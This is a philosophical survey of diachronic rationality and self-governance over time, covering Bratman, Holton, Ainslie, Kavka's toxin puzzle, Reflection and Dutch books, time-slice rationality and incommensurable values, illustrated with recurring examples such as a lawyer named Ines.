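Bratman uses self-governance to defend norms of rationality as well as to describe how people live. Ferrero (2012) discusses one such norm in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*. Under this norm, it is irrational for a person to abandon an intention when the time comes to act if she remains confident that she has adequate grounds for it. Sartre's student is therefore irrational under the norm, since he never came to think that his grounds for staying with his mother were inadequate.

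Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer with the example of a customer who thinks a red shirt and a blue one are equally good. He tells the salesperson that he'll take the red, then the blue, then the red again, then the blue. He is indecisive, but his standpoint never changes, because he thinks throughout that either shirt would do. It makes no important difference if he reserves the red shirt, goes to lunch and then buys the blue one. Bratman agrees that a person's standpoint can evolve without threatening her self-governance, so it would be odd if an unchanged standpoint that supported both options threatened it more.

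Ferrero adds that the norm makes a difference only where planning has had little effect. Suppose the student has already spent weeks arranging his mother's care around his being at home. Staying may now be the better option, which gives him a reason to stay without any special norm. If his plan has made no difference to how the options compare, it is hard to see what is wrong with changing it. Staying only because of the effort he has already put in would be the sunk-cost fallacy. A habit of shuffling can waste time and effort, which supports a general policy against it but doesn't make each switch irrational.

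Bratman's idea still has some merit when the switching is repeated. If a town council voted every month to switch between a plan for a bridge and a plan for a tunnel, each vote might be legitimate, but the council would hardly be governing the town's transport. A single change from bridge to tunnel would not deserve this criticism. The same seems true of a person, so switching plans is better evidence of poor self-governance when it becomes a pattern.

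Bratman (2021), in *Planning, time, and self-governance*, replies to the broader doubts in *On self-governance over time*. He argues that his notion does support the basic norms of planning and needn't involve unacceptable bootstrapping, in which a person creates a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. The conditions he places on the aim of self-governance help him avoid this. The student already has adequate grounds for staying with his mother, so the aim can add to them, but it would normally add nothing to a decision he saw no point in carrying out.

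But the aim of governing oneself over time may not be enough to support the norm against shuffling. Bratman concedes that when two options are non-comparable, a further consideration in favour of one doesn't necessarily make it better than the other. The student could care about governing himself over time and still be unable to rank staying above fighting. If he then went to fight, he would lose some self-governance, but he wouldn't be acting against the balance of his reasons, as the norm seems to require.

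Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, extends the doubts to the consistency of plans at a single time, where Tenenbaum had accepted Bratman's argument. Shemmer argues that self-governance doesn't give people a reason to keep their plans consistent on every occasion. They have general reasons to do so, and he thinks these are enough to preserve the central place Bratman gives to planning.

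### Whether people want to govern themselves

Millgram's review explains why Bratman wanted more than general reasons for sticking to plans. A rule against lying may have good results overall, but someone who follows it when a lie would clearly do more good can look like a rule-worshipper. Similarly, limited time and attention justify a general habit of not reconsidering plans, but they don't explain why Timna should stick to hers if reconsidering would be quick and lead to a better choice. Bratman hopes that people's concern for governing themselves gives them a reason to stick to their plans on each occasion.

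Millgram doubts that most people have this concern. He takes the popularity of romance novels and thrillers as a sign that many long to be swept away by passions or events. People also have children, take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims, and rearrange the day by mobile phone almost minute by minute. He concludes that self-governance is at most a low priority for them, well below convenience.

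These examples vary in strength. Someone can enjoy a thriller without wanting to be chased, and Millgram grants that having a desire differs from endorsing an end. Children disrupt weekend plans, but raising them is itself one of the longest plans most people undertake. The phone example is better evidence, if people really are abandoning their plans and not just filling in the details.

Millgram notes that Bratman at one point limits his discussion to people who care about self-governance. A harder objection is that many people let others run their lives, and those in charge still expect them to plan competently. Suppose a battalion commander has orders to cross a river and forgets to arrange boats. He has made the same mistake as a self-governing person who neglects the means to her own ends. The explanation ought to be the same in both cases, and it can't be that both people want to govern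 themselves.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the norms of planning from self-governance. It is much less of a problem for the four conditions as a description of self-governance, since the example of the commander shows only that people can need plans for other reasons too. The fourth condition is the easiest to challenge. If Ines finishes a long case out of concern for her client, with no particular interest in running her own life, it seems harsh to say that she governed herself any less.

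### Activities with a shape in time

Ferrero offers a different rationale for planning, which doesn't depend on wanting to govern oneself. He argues that intentions make possible activities that people couldn't otherwise engage in. A driver at a junction might compare two highways to the same city and choose one. After that, she can stay in her lane and follow the traffic without thinking about the whole journey. People building an arch, by contrast, have to act with the whole arch in mind at every stage, because each stone has its place in the finished structure and the arch may collapse if they stop before they put in the keystone.

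Ferrero calls activities of this second kind temporally unified, and he thinks they include many of the things people value most, such as friendships and making music. An ordinary conversation is temporally unified because each remark has to fit what came before and leave room for what comes next. If twelve speakers each know only one sentence of a paragraph, they can recite it in the right order, but only the person who composed it has made its argument.

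A trial has the same structure. Ines's opening speech commits her to producing evidence later, and a question she asks on Tuesday may matter only because of an argument she will make on Friday. The woman whose outlook changes every morning couldn't conduct a defence, though she could read out a closing speech someone else had written.

Ferrero asks for more than Bratman in one respect. He says that the unity must come from within, so it isn't enough for a person to trick or bribe her later self into doing each part. She has to expect that she will keep finding the activity worthwhile, either for her original reasons or for a rational development of them. The student who began her degree for status and finished it to help people might not meet this requirement, depending on whether her later reasons grew out of her earlier ones or merely happened to favour the same degree.

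But Ferrero thinks a single story rarely covers everything a person does, and doesn't need to. He accepts that different stretches of unity can overlap and conflict. In *Introduction to Part 7*, Ferrero (2022) also describes "dialectical" activities, such as some of the better friendships, whose point is always open to reconsideration. For example, Ines and her brother may have stayed close for thirty years while their idea of what they owe each other kept changing.

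Ferrero's rationale gives people a good reason to value their ability to plan, but it doesn't give Sartre's student a reason to keep his first plan. Caring for his mother and fighting with the Free French could each be a unified activity. The student would lose what Ferrero values only if he changed his mind so often that he could do neither.

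## Whether a past resolution can outweigh a present judgment

Sartre's student changes plans without changing his view of the options. More often, people drop a plan because they see the options differently when the time comes to act. Sometimes they have learned something, but sometimes the only change is that one of the options is now within reach.

### How preferences reverse

Suppose someone can have either 50 units of something she wants on day 10 or 100 units on day 15. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, which in its simplest form means:

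V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what a reward is worth to her now, A is its size, D is the delay in days, and k is how steeply she discounts. If k is 1 per day, her preference changes as the rewards get closer:

| Day | Value of 50 units on day 10 | Value of 100 units on day 15 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.55 | 100/16 = 6.25 | The larger, later reward |
| 6 | 50/5 = 10 | 100/10 = 10 | Neither |
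| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/6 = 16.7 | The smaller, sooner reward |

On day 0, waiting the extra five days raises the number she divides by from 11 to 16. That is less than double, so she prefers the doubled reward. On day 10, the same wait raises the number from 1 to 6, so she prefers the smaller reward.

Exponential discounting doesn't produce this reversal. A reward then loses the same fraction of its value for each day of delay, so V = A × d^D, where d is the fraction that survives one day. The larger reward always comes five days after the smaller one, so it is always worth 2 × d^5 times as much, and the passing of time alone doesn't change which one she prefers. If d is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.18, and she prefers the larger reward throughout. If she is more impatient and d is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.66, and she prefers the smaller one throughout.

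Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* uses Ainslie's curves to describe a smoker who wants to quit soon but, just before each cigarette, would rather smoke it. Her preferences don't contradict each other, since she can smoke this cigarette and still quit soon. But if she always acts on her strongest desire, she will never quit.

Preferences can change without judgments changing. The smoker might crave a cigarette and still think she shouldn't have it. Keeping her resolution would then mean following her judgment. But Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) quotes Holton's view that temptation often works "not simply by overcoming one's better judgement, but by corrupting one's judgement." According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, people who give in have therefore usually changed their minds about what is best, although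 addicts often haven't. Bales and Handfield (2021) think such shifts are common enough to threaten the authority of resolutions in general.

### One glass at the party

Bratman uses a party as his example. Suppose Ines has to be in court on Friday. On Thursday morning, she resolves to drink only one glass of wine at a colleague's leaving party that evening. She knows that at the party she will think a few more glasses are worth it, and that on Friday she would regret drinking them.

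If she stops at one glass, she acts against her present judgment, which normally counts as a failure of self-governance. If she keeps drinking, she breaks the connection between her intentions that is part of governing herself over time. Bratman therefore finds that neither course is a clear case of self-governance over time, even though common sense treats willpower as a central example.

At 22 Ines resolved to become a prosecutor, but by 32 she judged defence work to be better. If past resolutions always outweighed present judgments, she ought to have ignored what she had learned about prison. It is easy to side with her morning resolution over her judgment at the party, but an account of willpower has to explain why that resolution should count for more than her resolution to become a prosecutor.

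### Refusing to reconsider

Holton treats a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. He separates weakness of will from akrasia. A man who believes he should give up meat but has never intended to is akratic. He is weak-willed only if he resolves to give it up and then abandons the resolution too readily. Keeping a resolution can also be a fault. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue.

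Holton thinks that people keep their resolutions by using willpower, which he compares to a muscle, and that willpower works by stopping them from reconsidering. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) says that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should drop it, and then keep it anyway. But he says it can be rational not to reconsider, even if one would drop the resolution after doing so. If Ines has resolved to stop after one glass and never asks herself whether to have a second, she never forms the judgment that she should have it, so she doesn't act against her judgment by stopping.

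In an example from the notes, a captain is defending a ship whose instruments show only roughly where an attack is coming from. She decides to fire a barrage across the whole area when the time comes, and turns to other threats. If she stopped to calculate, she would fire a single missile instead, but it is still sensible for her not to stop.

Holton supports his claim that willpower is a separate faculty with experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. This evidence has looked weaker since 2016, when more than 20 laboratories jointly tested for this kind of effect and found almost none. Holton himself acknowledged that the experiments don't show that willpower works by preventing reconsideration.

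Leaving the question closed is good advice for people who can follow it, but Bratman points out that people often reconsider. By nine o'clock, Ines may already be arguing with herself about having another glass. Liberman objects that an intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the intention it is supposed to protect. If Ines can talk herself into drinking more, she can presumably talk herself into reconsidering whether to. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar problem for any account that relies on a second intention or desire to support the first.

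*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that someone who has already reconsidered can treat her earlier judgment as she would another person's disagreement. Bratman doubts that this is enough, partly because Ines will think at the party that her earlier judgment was wrong. That seems too quick. If a sober friend told her to stop, she would have reason to listen, especially since she knows that drinking wine makes another glass seem like a good idea. Her own sober judgment deserves at least as much respect. This also explains why her career is different, since she knew far more about prison at 32 than at 22.

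Bratman's other objection is stronger. On this view, the resolution itself makes no difference, because Ines would have the same evidence if she had merely thought on Thursday morning that one glass was enough, without resolving anything.

### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie treats a person as a series of selves whose interests partly conflict. An earlier self can't force a later one to hold out, but each can treat its own choice as a precedent. On Holton's reconstruction, a smoker needs to believe that she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette and will never quit if she doesn't. She is then choosing between those two futures when she decides whether to smoke it.

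Grouping choices together can reverse a hyperbolic preference. In the earlier example, two days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 16.7 and the larger one is worth 12.5. But if the same choice recurs every ten days, and she believes she will choose the same way the next three times as she does now, the four larger rewards together are worth slightly more to her than the four smaller ones, by 24.3 to 24.2. The method is much less effective at the last moment. With discounting this steep, on day 10 she would have to group about 1,500 such choices, spread over more than 40 years.

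Ainslie's approach removes the dilemma, because Ines now judges at the party that she should stop. But the beliefs it relies on are often false. Holton notes that many people give up smoking only after several failed attempts, and that refusing the first cigarette may be the easy part. Ines could also correctly reason that this colleague will leave only once. It would be odd if she could govern herself only by overlooking such facts.

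Holton adds that keeping a resolution feels different from having one desire stronger than another. It usually takes effort, and people who give in feel guilt or shame that they don't feel about a dish they decided not to order.

### Caring about governing oneself

Bratman appeals to Ines's aim of governing her own life over time, the last of his four conditions. He doesn't think it is enough to say that her resolution represents her standpoint at the party, because it is unclear why it should do so more than her present evaluation does.

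At the party, Ines leans towards more wine. But she also cares about governing herself over time, and because she resolved to stop at one glass, stopping there would help her do that. If she cares about this enough, the things that matter to her, taken together, favour stopping. Her judgment about the wine depends on what matters to her, so it can shift back in favour of stopping. She can then both keep her resolution and follow her present judgment.

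This doesn't always happen. If an old friend turned up with something to celebrate, Ines's other concerns might matter more to her. Bratman thinks she could still be governing herself that evening, but not over the period her plan covered.

Bratman's answer accounts for both sides of the dilemma, but it makes the resolution something Ines considers when she judges, so strictly speaking the resolution never outweighs her judgment. Liberman's objection to Holton may apply here too. If wine and good company can distort Ines's view of a second glass, they can also make running her own life seem less important than it did at breakfast.

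### The toxin puzzle

If the goal of self-governance supported acting on every earlier intention, it would support acting on some absurd ones. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind.

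The money is hard to win because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink it. The billionaire's terms also rule out hiring a hypnotist or giving yourself a new reason to drink, for example by signing a contract to hand your fortune to a political party you dislike if you don't. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, any more than they can believe whatever they want. The million dollars gives you a reason to form the intention, but what you can intend depends on your reasons for doing the thing itself.

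Now suppose that you somehow form the intention and receive the money. Drinking the toxin would connect your intentions in much the same way as stopping at one glass connects Ines's. So the end of governing yourself over time seems to favour drinking it. Bratman doesn't think it is enough to reply that avoiding illness matters more to you, since he has allowed that the same end can outweigh the pleasure of wine. He looks instead at how you would later regard your choice, given what you knew when you made it. Hinchman sets out the contrast between the two kinds of case:

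| | If you follow through | If you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | You expect no regret | You expect regret |
| Toxin | You expect regret | You expect no regret |

Bratman thinks this later attitude matters because a plan often extends beyond the action. Ines's plan for the party includes Friday, when she will look back on how she did. If she stops at one glass, her action fits both what she resolved on Thursday morning and what she will think on Friday. Your plan for getting the million likewise extends beyond drinking the toxin. Drinking it would fit your intention at midnight, but not your view afterwards, when you would be ill for nothing. So the goal of governing yourself over time doesn't support drinking it.

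Holton is less sure that drinking would be a mistake. He suggests that people may be unable to form the intention even if forming it would not be irrational, and asks how we would bring up children in a world where such offers were common. We already teach them to treat a promise as settling the matter. Someone taught to treat an intention to drink a toxin the same way might end up a million dollars richer than Bratman's planner. But a promise gives her a reason to act that she can explain to others, and it is hard to see what reason she could give for drinking the toxin once she has the money.

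### Regret after a change of values

A person may expect to regret something only because her values will have changed by then. Hinchman imagines you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents. You love them now, so you plan to spend a week with them first to show them how much. You expect to regret that week afterwards and to keep regretting it. The visit looks like drinking the toxin by Bratman's test, but you can easily intend to make it, and it would be strange to call the visit a lapse in self-governance.

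Hinchman thinks more ordinary changes raise the same problem. Someone may expect to become more conservative with age, or so bitter that she regrets nearly everything she did when she was young. Neither expectation has to stop her from making plans now.

Bratman could reply that the plan to visit your parents ends when you leave their house, so what you will think once you are in the cult doesn't matter. But he would then need a principled reason to end this plan early while extending the toxin plan to include your later regret. The obvious reason is that you would regret the toxin because of values you already had when you drank it, whereas you would regret the visit because of values the cult gave you. That seems right, but it means later regret doesn't have authority just because it comes later.

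Ignoring every regret that comes from new values would also be a mistake. If Ines had known at 22 that ten years around the courts would make her regret becoming a prosecutor, she would have had good reason to ask what she would learn there.

Hinchman replaces the regret a person expects with the regret she projects. When she forms an intention, she imagines a future that makes sense in terms of it, which may differ from the one she expects. She can't form the intention if, in that imagined future, she would fairly regret having trusted it and ask herself, "What on earth was I thinking?" The regret the cult will produce is therefore irrelevant, as is the bitterness of old age.

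But Hinchman's planning addict, who has resolved to give up drugs, can still imagine looking back without regret on having bought them "just one more time." At the party, Ines could just as easily imagine being glad on Friday that she had the extra wine. Hinchman accepts that the addict's plan can be rationally stable. Projected regret may therefore help explain how people hold on to their intentions, but it doesn't show which intentions express their own standpoint.

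### Whether time creates a special problem

Velleman thinks that acting on a past decision needs explaining even when the person isn't tempted to do otherwise. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero credits him with the point that someone who decides today what to do tomorrow will still be able to choose when tomorrow comes, so deciding is unlike lighting a fuse. Velleman argues that her decision must therefore give her later self a reason to carry it out. Otherwise, the decision either doesn't control what she does tomorrow or makes her later self its passive instrument.

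Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that a resolution, much like a promise, gives a person an additional reason to act, which can make it rational to keep the resolution even after temptation has changed her judgment. Ferrero, in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a decision instead gives her a reason to set aside some considerations she would otherwise weigh, because her earlier self normally counts as an expert on the question.

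Nefsky and Tenenbaum think that a person in this position is just following her own decision. They argue that Velleman's puzzle depends on two incompatible ideas of a person. Other people can persuade, pay or force Ines to do something, but they can't form her intentions for her. So her earlier self can decide what she will do only if her earlier and later selves are the same agent, but it could manipulate her merely by deciding only if they were different agents. The puzzle disappears once we consistently treat her as one agent who lasts through time. Walking to a library also takes time, and we don't find it puzzling that someone who arrives there is acting freely on the intention she had when she set out.

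They add that a requirement to be consistent can be used to control someone, just as a robber's threat can. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to wash his clothes and knows that she is about to clean her whole house. He scatters his dirty clothes on her floor and blocks the doors so that she can't get rid of them. Consistency now requires her either to do his laundry or to give up her plan, but he has plainly manipulated her.

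Nefsky and Tenenbaum don't think temptation makes decisions over time special either. In one of their examples, a woman has resolved to spend the evening finishing a quilt for her aunt. She repeats "quilt for auntie!" to herself to avoid thinking about an invitation to karaoke. In another, a woman's wedding ring falls into a deep, cold pool and she dives in at once. She has no earlier resolution to protect, but she too avoids weighing the pros and cons, for fear that the cold will make her give up. Both women avoid deliberating because they know their judgment is unreliable just then.

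But if someone really has changed her mind and acts on her earlier view anyway, Nefsky and Tenenbaum think she is at best akratic and isn't acting autonomously. On their view, if Ines has reconsidered properly and still thinks the extra wine is worth it, she doesn't govern herself by refusing it.

They are convincing about ordinary decisions, and Velleman's demand for a new reason seems unnecessary there. But Ines still needs a way to tell a real change of mind from a judgment that temptation has corrupted. Ferrero (2014) offers some help in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, arguing that rationality itself puts little pressure on people to keep the same attitudes over long periods, beyond requiring them not to arbitrarily reject the ones they have retained. A person has grounds for rejecting an attitude if she suspects that she has retained it inaccurately, or that she lacked the information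 or expertise to form it well. Ines had such grounds for giving up her resolve to prosecute, because she formed it when she knew little about prison. She has none for rejecting her resolution about the wine, because when she made it on Thursday morning she was sober and already knew about the party, the court hearing and her weakness for a second glass.

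## Whether people must be consistent over time at all

If Ines needs grounds for rejecting a past resolution, her earlier attitudes must bear on what it is rational for her to think and do now. Some philosophers deny this, because they think rationality concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together, and fit her evidence, at a single time. On their view, disagreeing with her earlier self is no more of a fault than disagreeing with her neighbour. The view is more plausible for some attitudes than for others, so beliefs, preferences and life stories need separate treatment.

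### Betting against your future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which links what a person believes now to what she expects to believe later. It uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r

On the supposition that she will later have a certain level of confidence in a claim, a person should have that same level of confidence in it now. If Ines thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 80% or 40% sure that it will rain on Saturday, she should be 60% sure today. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes this as treating one's future selves as experts.

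Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Suppose Ines is 50% sure of rain on Saturday but knows that tomorrow she will be 80% sure. A bookmaker deals in tickets that pay $1 if it rains. Today she values a ticket at 50 cents, so she is willing to sell him one at that price. Tomorrow she will value it at 80 cents, so she will be willing to buy it back for that much. If she makes both trades, she loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

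The argument also covers people who don't know what they will think. Suppose Ines gives herself a 50% chance of being 65% sure tomorrow that the jury will acquit her client. She also thinks that if she does end up 65% sure, she will be too gloomy, and that the right figure will be 75%. This violates Reflection. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden sets out three bets that exploit credences like these. The bookmaker offers the first two today, and the third tomorrow only if she is then 65% sure:

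| | 65% sure tomorrow, client acquitted | 65% sure tomorrow, client convicted | Not 65% sure tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $25 | Loses $75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $5 | Wins $5 | Loses $5 |
| Bet 3 | Loses $35 | Wins $65 | Not offered |
| Total | Loses $5 | Loses $5 | Loses $5 |

Each bet looks exactly fair to her when she accepts it, so a cent on top would be enough to persuade her.

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen replied that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a couple in the same way. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. If a wife is 50% sure of rain and her husband is 80% sure, the bookmaker can buy the ticket from her for 50 cents and sell it to him for 80. The couple loses 30 cents whether or not it rains, but neither of them is irrational, and nobody thinks that married people must agree about the weather. The guaranteed loss shows only that two sets of opinions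 differ, not that it is a fault for one person's opinions to differ between two days, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Reflection also has implausible consequences. At breakfast on the day of the party, Ines may know that by eleven that night she will be 90% sure that she'll be sharp in court the next morning, because wine has that effect on her. Under Reflection, she should already be 90% sure at breakfast. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that his critics' examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw a period in which he wouldn't be thinking properly. His reply doesn't rely on betting arguments. He had already suggested a different basis for the principle in 1984, when he compared having an opinion to making a promise. Someone who says "I promise to come, but I probably won't" undermines her own promise, and he thought that a person who distrusts her own future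 opinions similarly fails to stand behind them. That seems right about opinions a person will reach by methods she trusts, but Ines has no reason to stand behind an opinion that wine will cause.

These problems could also affect Conditionalization, the more popular principle that when a person learns E, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. Conditionalization has a betting argument too, and Briggs points out that if Reflection is not a real requirement, arguments of this kind become suspect in general. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) separates the two principles on the grounds that the argument for Reflection assumes people are infallible about their own credences. Without that assumption, someone who violates Reflection but follows Conditionalization needn't face a sure loss, whereas someone who updates by any other rule still does. Mahtani, in *Dutch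 Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, also concludes that the argument for Reflection fails, but leaves open whether the one for Conditionalization works.

Only a modest version of Reflection survives. Under it, Ines should defer to her future opinion if she will know more by then and will be thinking at least as clearly. But she should defer to a weather forecaster for the same reason, so it no longer matters that the future opinion is her own.

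### Rationality one moment at a time

Hedden generalises this point. He imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who accepts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new, and a conference where physicists hold the same range of views. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't, which suggests that people have to agree with themselves over time in a way that they don't have to agree with others. Hedden thinks the difference is in the evidence. The physicists at the conference have presumably seen different data, but Frank's evidence stays the same all day. If the physicists all had exactly the same evidence, they ought to agree too.

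His theory, time-slice rationality, has two parts. The attitudes a person ought to have at a given time don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times. And her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. The philosopher Sarah Moss defended a similar view in 2015, that a person is rational over time only because she is rational at each moment.

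In one argument, Hedden imagines a machine that scans and destroys a traveller in New York and builds two exact copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. But if the Los Angeles copy learns something about physics, we can work out what she ought to believe without settling that question, because we only need to know what evidence she has. A rule that ties her beliefs to those of her earlier self would require us to decide first whether she is the original traveller.

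Hedden also explains why a sure loss needn't involve irrationality. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but they both do worse if they both betray than if they both stay silent. Ines today and Ines tomorrow are in a similar position with the bookmaker. Each thinks her own bets are worth taking, whatever the other does, but each would rather neither had bet than both had. Unlike most prisoners, they care about each other, and they lose money because they disagree about which bets will pay.

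One objection is that sane people's beliefs are fairly stable, and a theory of rationality ought to explain why. Hedden answers that evidence usually accumulates slowly. If any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, and a person has those credences at every moment, her beliefs will change only as her evidence does. As long as she forgets nothing, she will also have followed Conditionalization without trying to. If she forgets something, her credences may change in a way that breaks the rule. Hedden's view implies that this isn't irrational, which he counts in its favour.

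Much depends on the claim that evidence supports only one set of credences. This claim is bold, since jurors who have sat through the same trial often disagree without seeming unreasonable. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background knowledge, and that falling short of ideal rationality doesn't make anyone foolish. If he is wrong, Frank could switch between permissible views all day. Hedden's fallback is that it is irrational to have a policy of dropping one's current views for no reason. A person has or lacks such a policy at a given moment, so this rule doesn't require consistency over time. But he admits that people don't always act on their policies, so the rule might still allow some wild swings.

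Critics have raised other objections to the explanation. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, argues that the most promising attempts to reproduce the effects of Conditionalization with rules for single moments fail. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that some norms govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments do not refute them. For example, someone can hold defensible beliefs at the start and end of a train of thought and still have reasoned badly in between. A defender of time-slices can accept rules for reasoning, but would say that they matter because they tend to leave people with better beliefs at particular moments.

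Ferrero points out that somebody who existed only for an instant couldn't be under any pressure to be rational, because correcting a mistake takes time. But he agrees with much of Hedden's picture. He describes a person who can't retain evidence, so her beliefs keep changing to fit the evidence she has at each moment. He considers her unfortunate but perfectly rational. He thinks a person goes wrong if she can retain her beliefs but throws them out arbitrarily, because she undermines her ability to learn anything that takes more than a moment.

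So having held a belief in the past is, by itself, little reason to keep it. Ines doesn't owe it to her younger self to go on believing that prison deters crime. She should believe whatever the evidence supports, and she shouldn't discard on a whim what she has learned.

### Two swaps and a lost week's holiday

It is harder to say whether preferences must be consistent over time, because there may be no fact for them to track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

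Options like these make a strange kind of loss possible. Let A be a job with the prosecutor, A+ the same job with an extra week's holiday, and B a job with the public defender. Ines prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B. She holds an offer of A+ and makes two swaps:

1. She gives up A+ for B, which is permissible because A+ isn't better than B.
2. She gives up B for A, which is permissible because B isn't better than A.

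She now has the prosecutor's job without the extra week. Her preferences never changed, and unlike with the bets, her attitudes didn't commit her to making either swap. She has merely shuffled, like Sartre's student, but in her case we can say exactly what she lost.

Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, uses choices between options that can't be ranked to argue that an intention creates a requirement of consistency rather than a reason. On his view, deciding on A+ gave Ines no new reason to keep it. If intentions were reasons, people could justify a bad course of action just by deciding on it. The consistency requirement is different. Someone who intends an end must also intend the means she believes necessary, even if the end isn't worth pursuing and so gives her no reason to take them. In the same way, Ines must act on her intention to keep A+ unless she deliberately repudiates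 it. She is at fault if she drifts into the second job while still intending to keep the first. But she can repudiate an intention without a reason, so his view allows her to make both swaps if she properly changes her mind each time.

This explains why people rarely change their minds repeatedly and end up back where they started, since most carry on with what they decided. It doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who does this while fully aware of each change of mind.

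In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that when two options seem impossible to rank, "better" is vague in the same way that "redder" is. Some purples are clearly redder than a certain reddish orange, some clearly aren't, and others are borderline. We could make "redder" precise by drawing a line among the purples, and there are many acceptable places to draw it. The alternative view is that neither option is better and they definitely aren't equal, which would be a further kind of relation between them rather than vagueness.

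Suppose he is right, and suppose that each way of making "better" precise ranks all three jobs. On some of these rankings, A+ is above B, so the first swap made things worse. On the rest, B is at least as good as A+ and therefore better than A, so the second swap made things worse. Ines therefore made at least one bad swap on every ranking, though there is no fact about which. The two swaps together have a defect that neither definitely has by itself.

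This still isn't a requirement to be consistent over time. If Ines can see both offers coming, she can work out at the start that she has a reason not to plan on taking both, because she would rather keep A+ than end up with A. If the second offer comes as a surprise, A+ is already gone, and wishing she still had it doesn't make B any better than A. She was unlucky, like someone who sold her shares the day before they rose.

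Real changes of preference can be much more expensive without being irrational. A couple might sell their city flat, buy a farmhouse, and pay a good deal more to move back five years later. They may have loved the farmhouse until their children left home. A requirement to avoid all such losses would in effect forbid people from finding out what they like. But if the couple's preferences flipped whenever an option came within reach, they would keep making choices that they judge to be bad when thinking clearly.

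People don't have to keep the same preferences over time, but they need to look ahead and avoid losses that they can see are pointless.

### What self-governance can require without rationality

A person could be rational at every moment and still fail to run her life, like the town council that kept switching between a bridge and a tunnel. If Ines kept switching between career plans in the same way, we could complain that she wasn't governing her career, even if none of her decisions was irrational.

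A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the example of finishing a bachelor's degree, which takes time and a fairly stable commitment to some subject. Hedden can say that a student ought, at each moment, to intend whatever her present evidence and desires support. But he doesn't think rationality governs the whole sequence of actions, because completing it requires her later selves to cooperate, and she can't make their decisions for them now. Self-governance over time is achieved across such a sequence, so we can't tell whether she has it by assessing each moment separately.

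Self-governance need not bring back everything that Hedden removed. The council had to keep to one plan only until it had built something. Ines's decisions likewise need to connect only for as long as it takes to finish what she is doing. She can forget why she chose law, change her mind about prison and come to dislike her colleagues, as long as she can still see a case through. The connection may not even require her to be the same person throughout. If the copy in Los Angeles continued a novel that the traveller had half written, the writing could be as connected as any other, whether or not the copy is the traveller.

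Inconsistency over time also differs from believing something against the evidence, which is a mistake. If Ines abandons a career on a whim, she has governed less of her life, but she may not have made a mistake, and she may not mind. Consistency over time is necessary for self-governance in roughly the way that regular practice is necessary for playing the violin. The requirement applies to people who govern themselves or want to, and others aren't open to criticism for not meeting it.

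### Lives as stories

Some philosophers think that a well-run life needs more than connected plans and should also make sense as a story. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that actions are intelligible only as episodes in a history. A man who is digging may be gardening, taking exercise, getting ready for winter or pleasing his wife, and we can't say which until we know how the digging fits into the history of his garden or his marriage. MacIntyre then argued that the unity of a whole life is the unity of a quest, in which a person tries to find out what a good life for her would be.

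In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman proposed that people make themselves into persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. A person must be able to explain, when it is appropriate to ask, why she does what she does, but she needn't write or recite an autobiography. Her story must also fit the basic facts, so a man who is convinced that he commanded an army at Waterloo does not meet this requirement.

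Velleman connects stories with self-governance more directly. He holds that people want to make sense to themselves and tend to do what makes sense given what they have been doing. In one of his examples, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops until he can remember. On this view, a person both keeps a running account of herself and acts to make it true.

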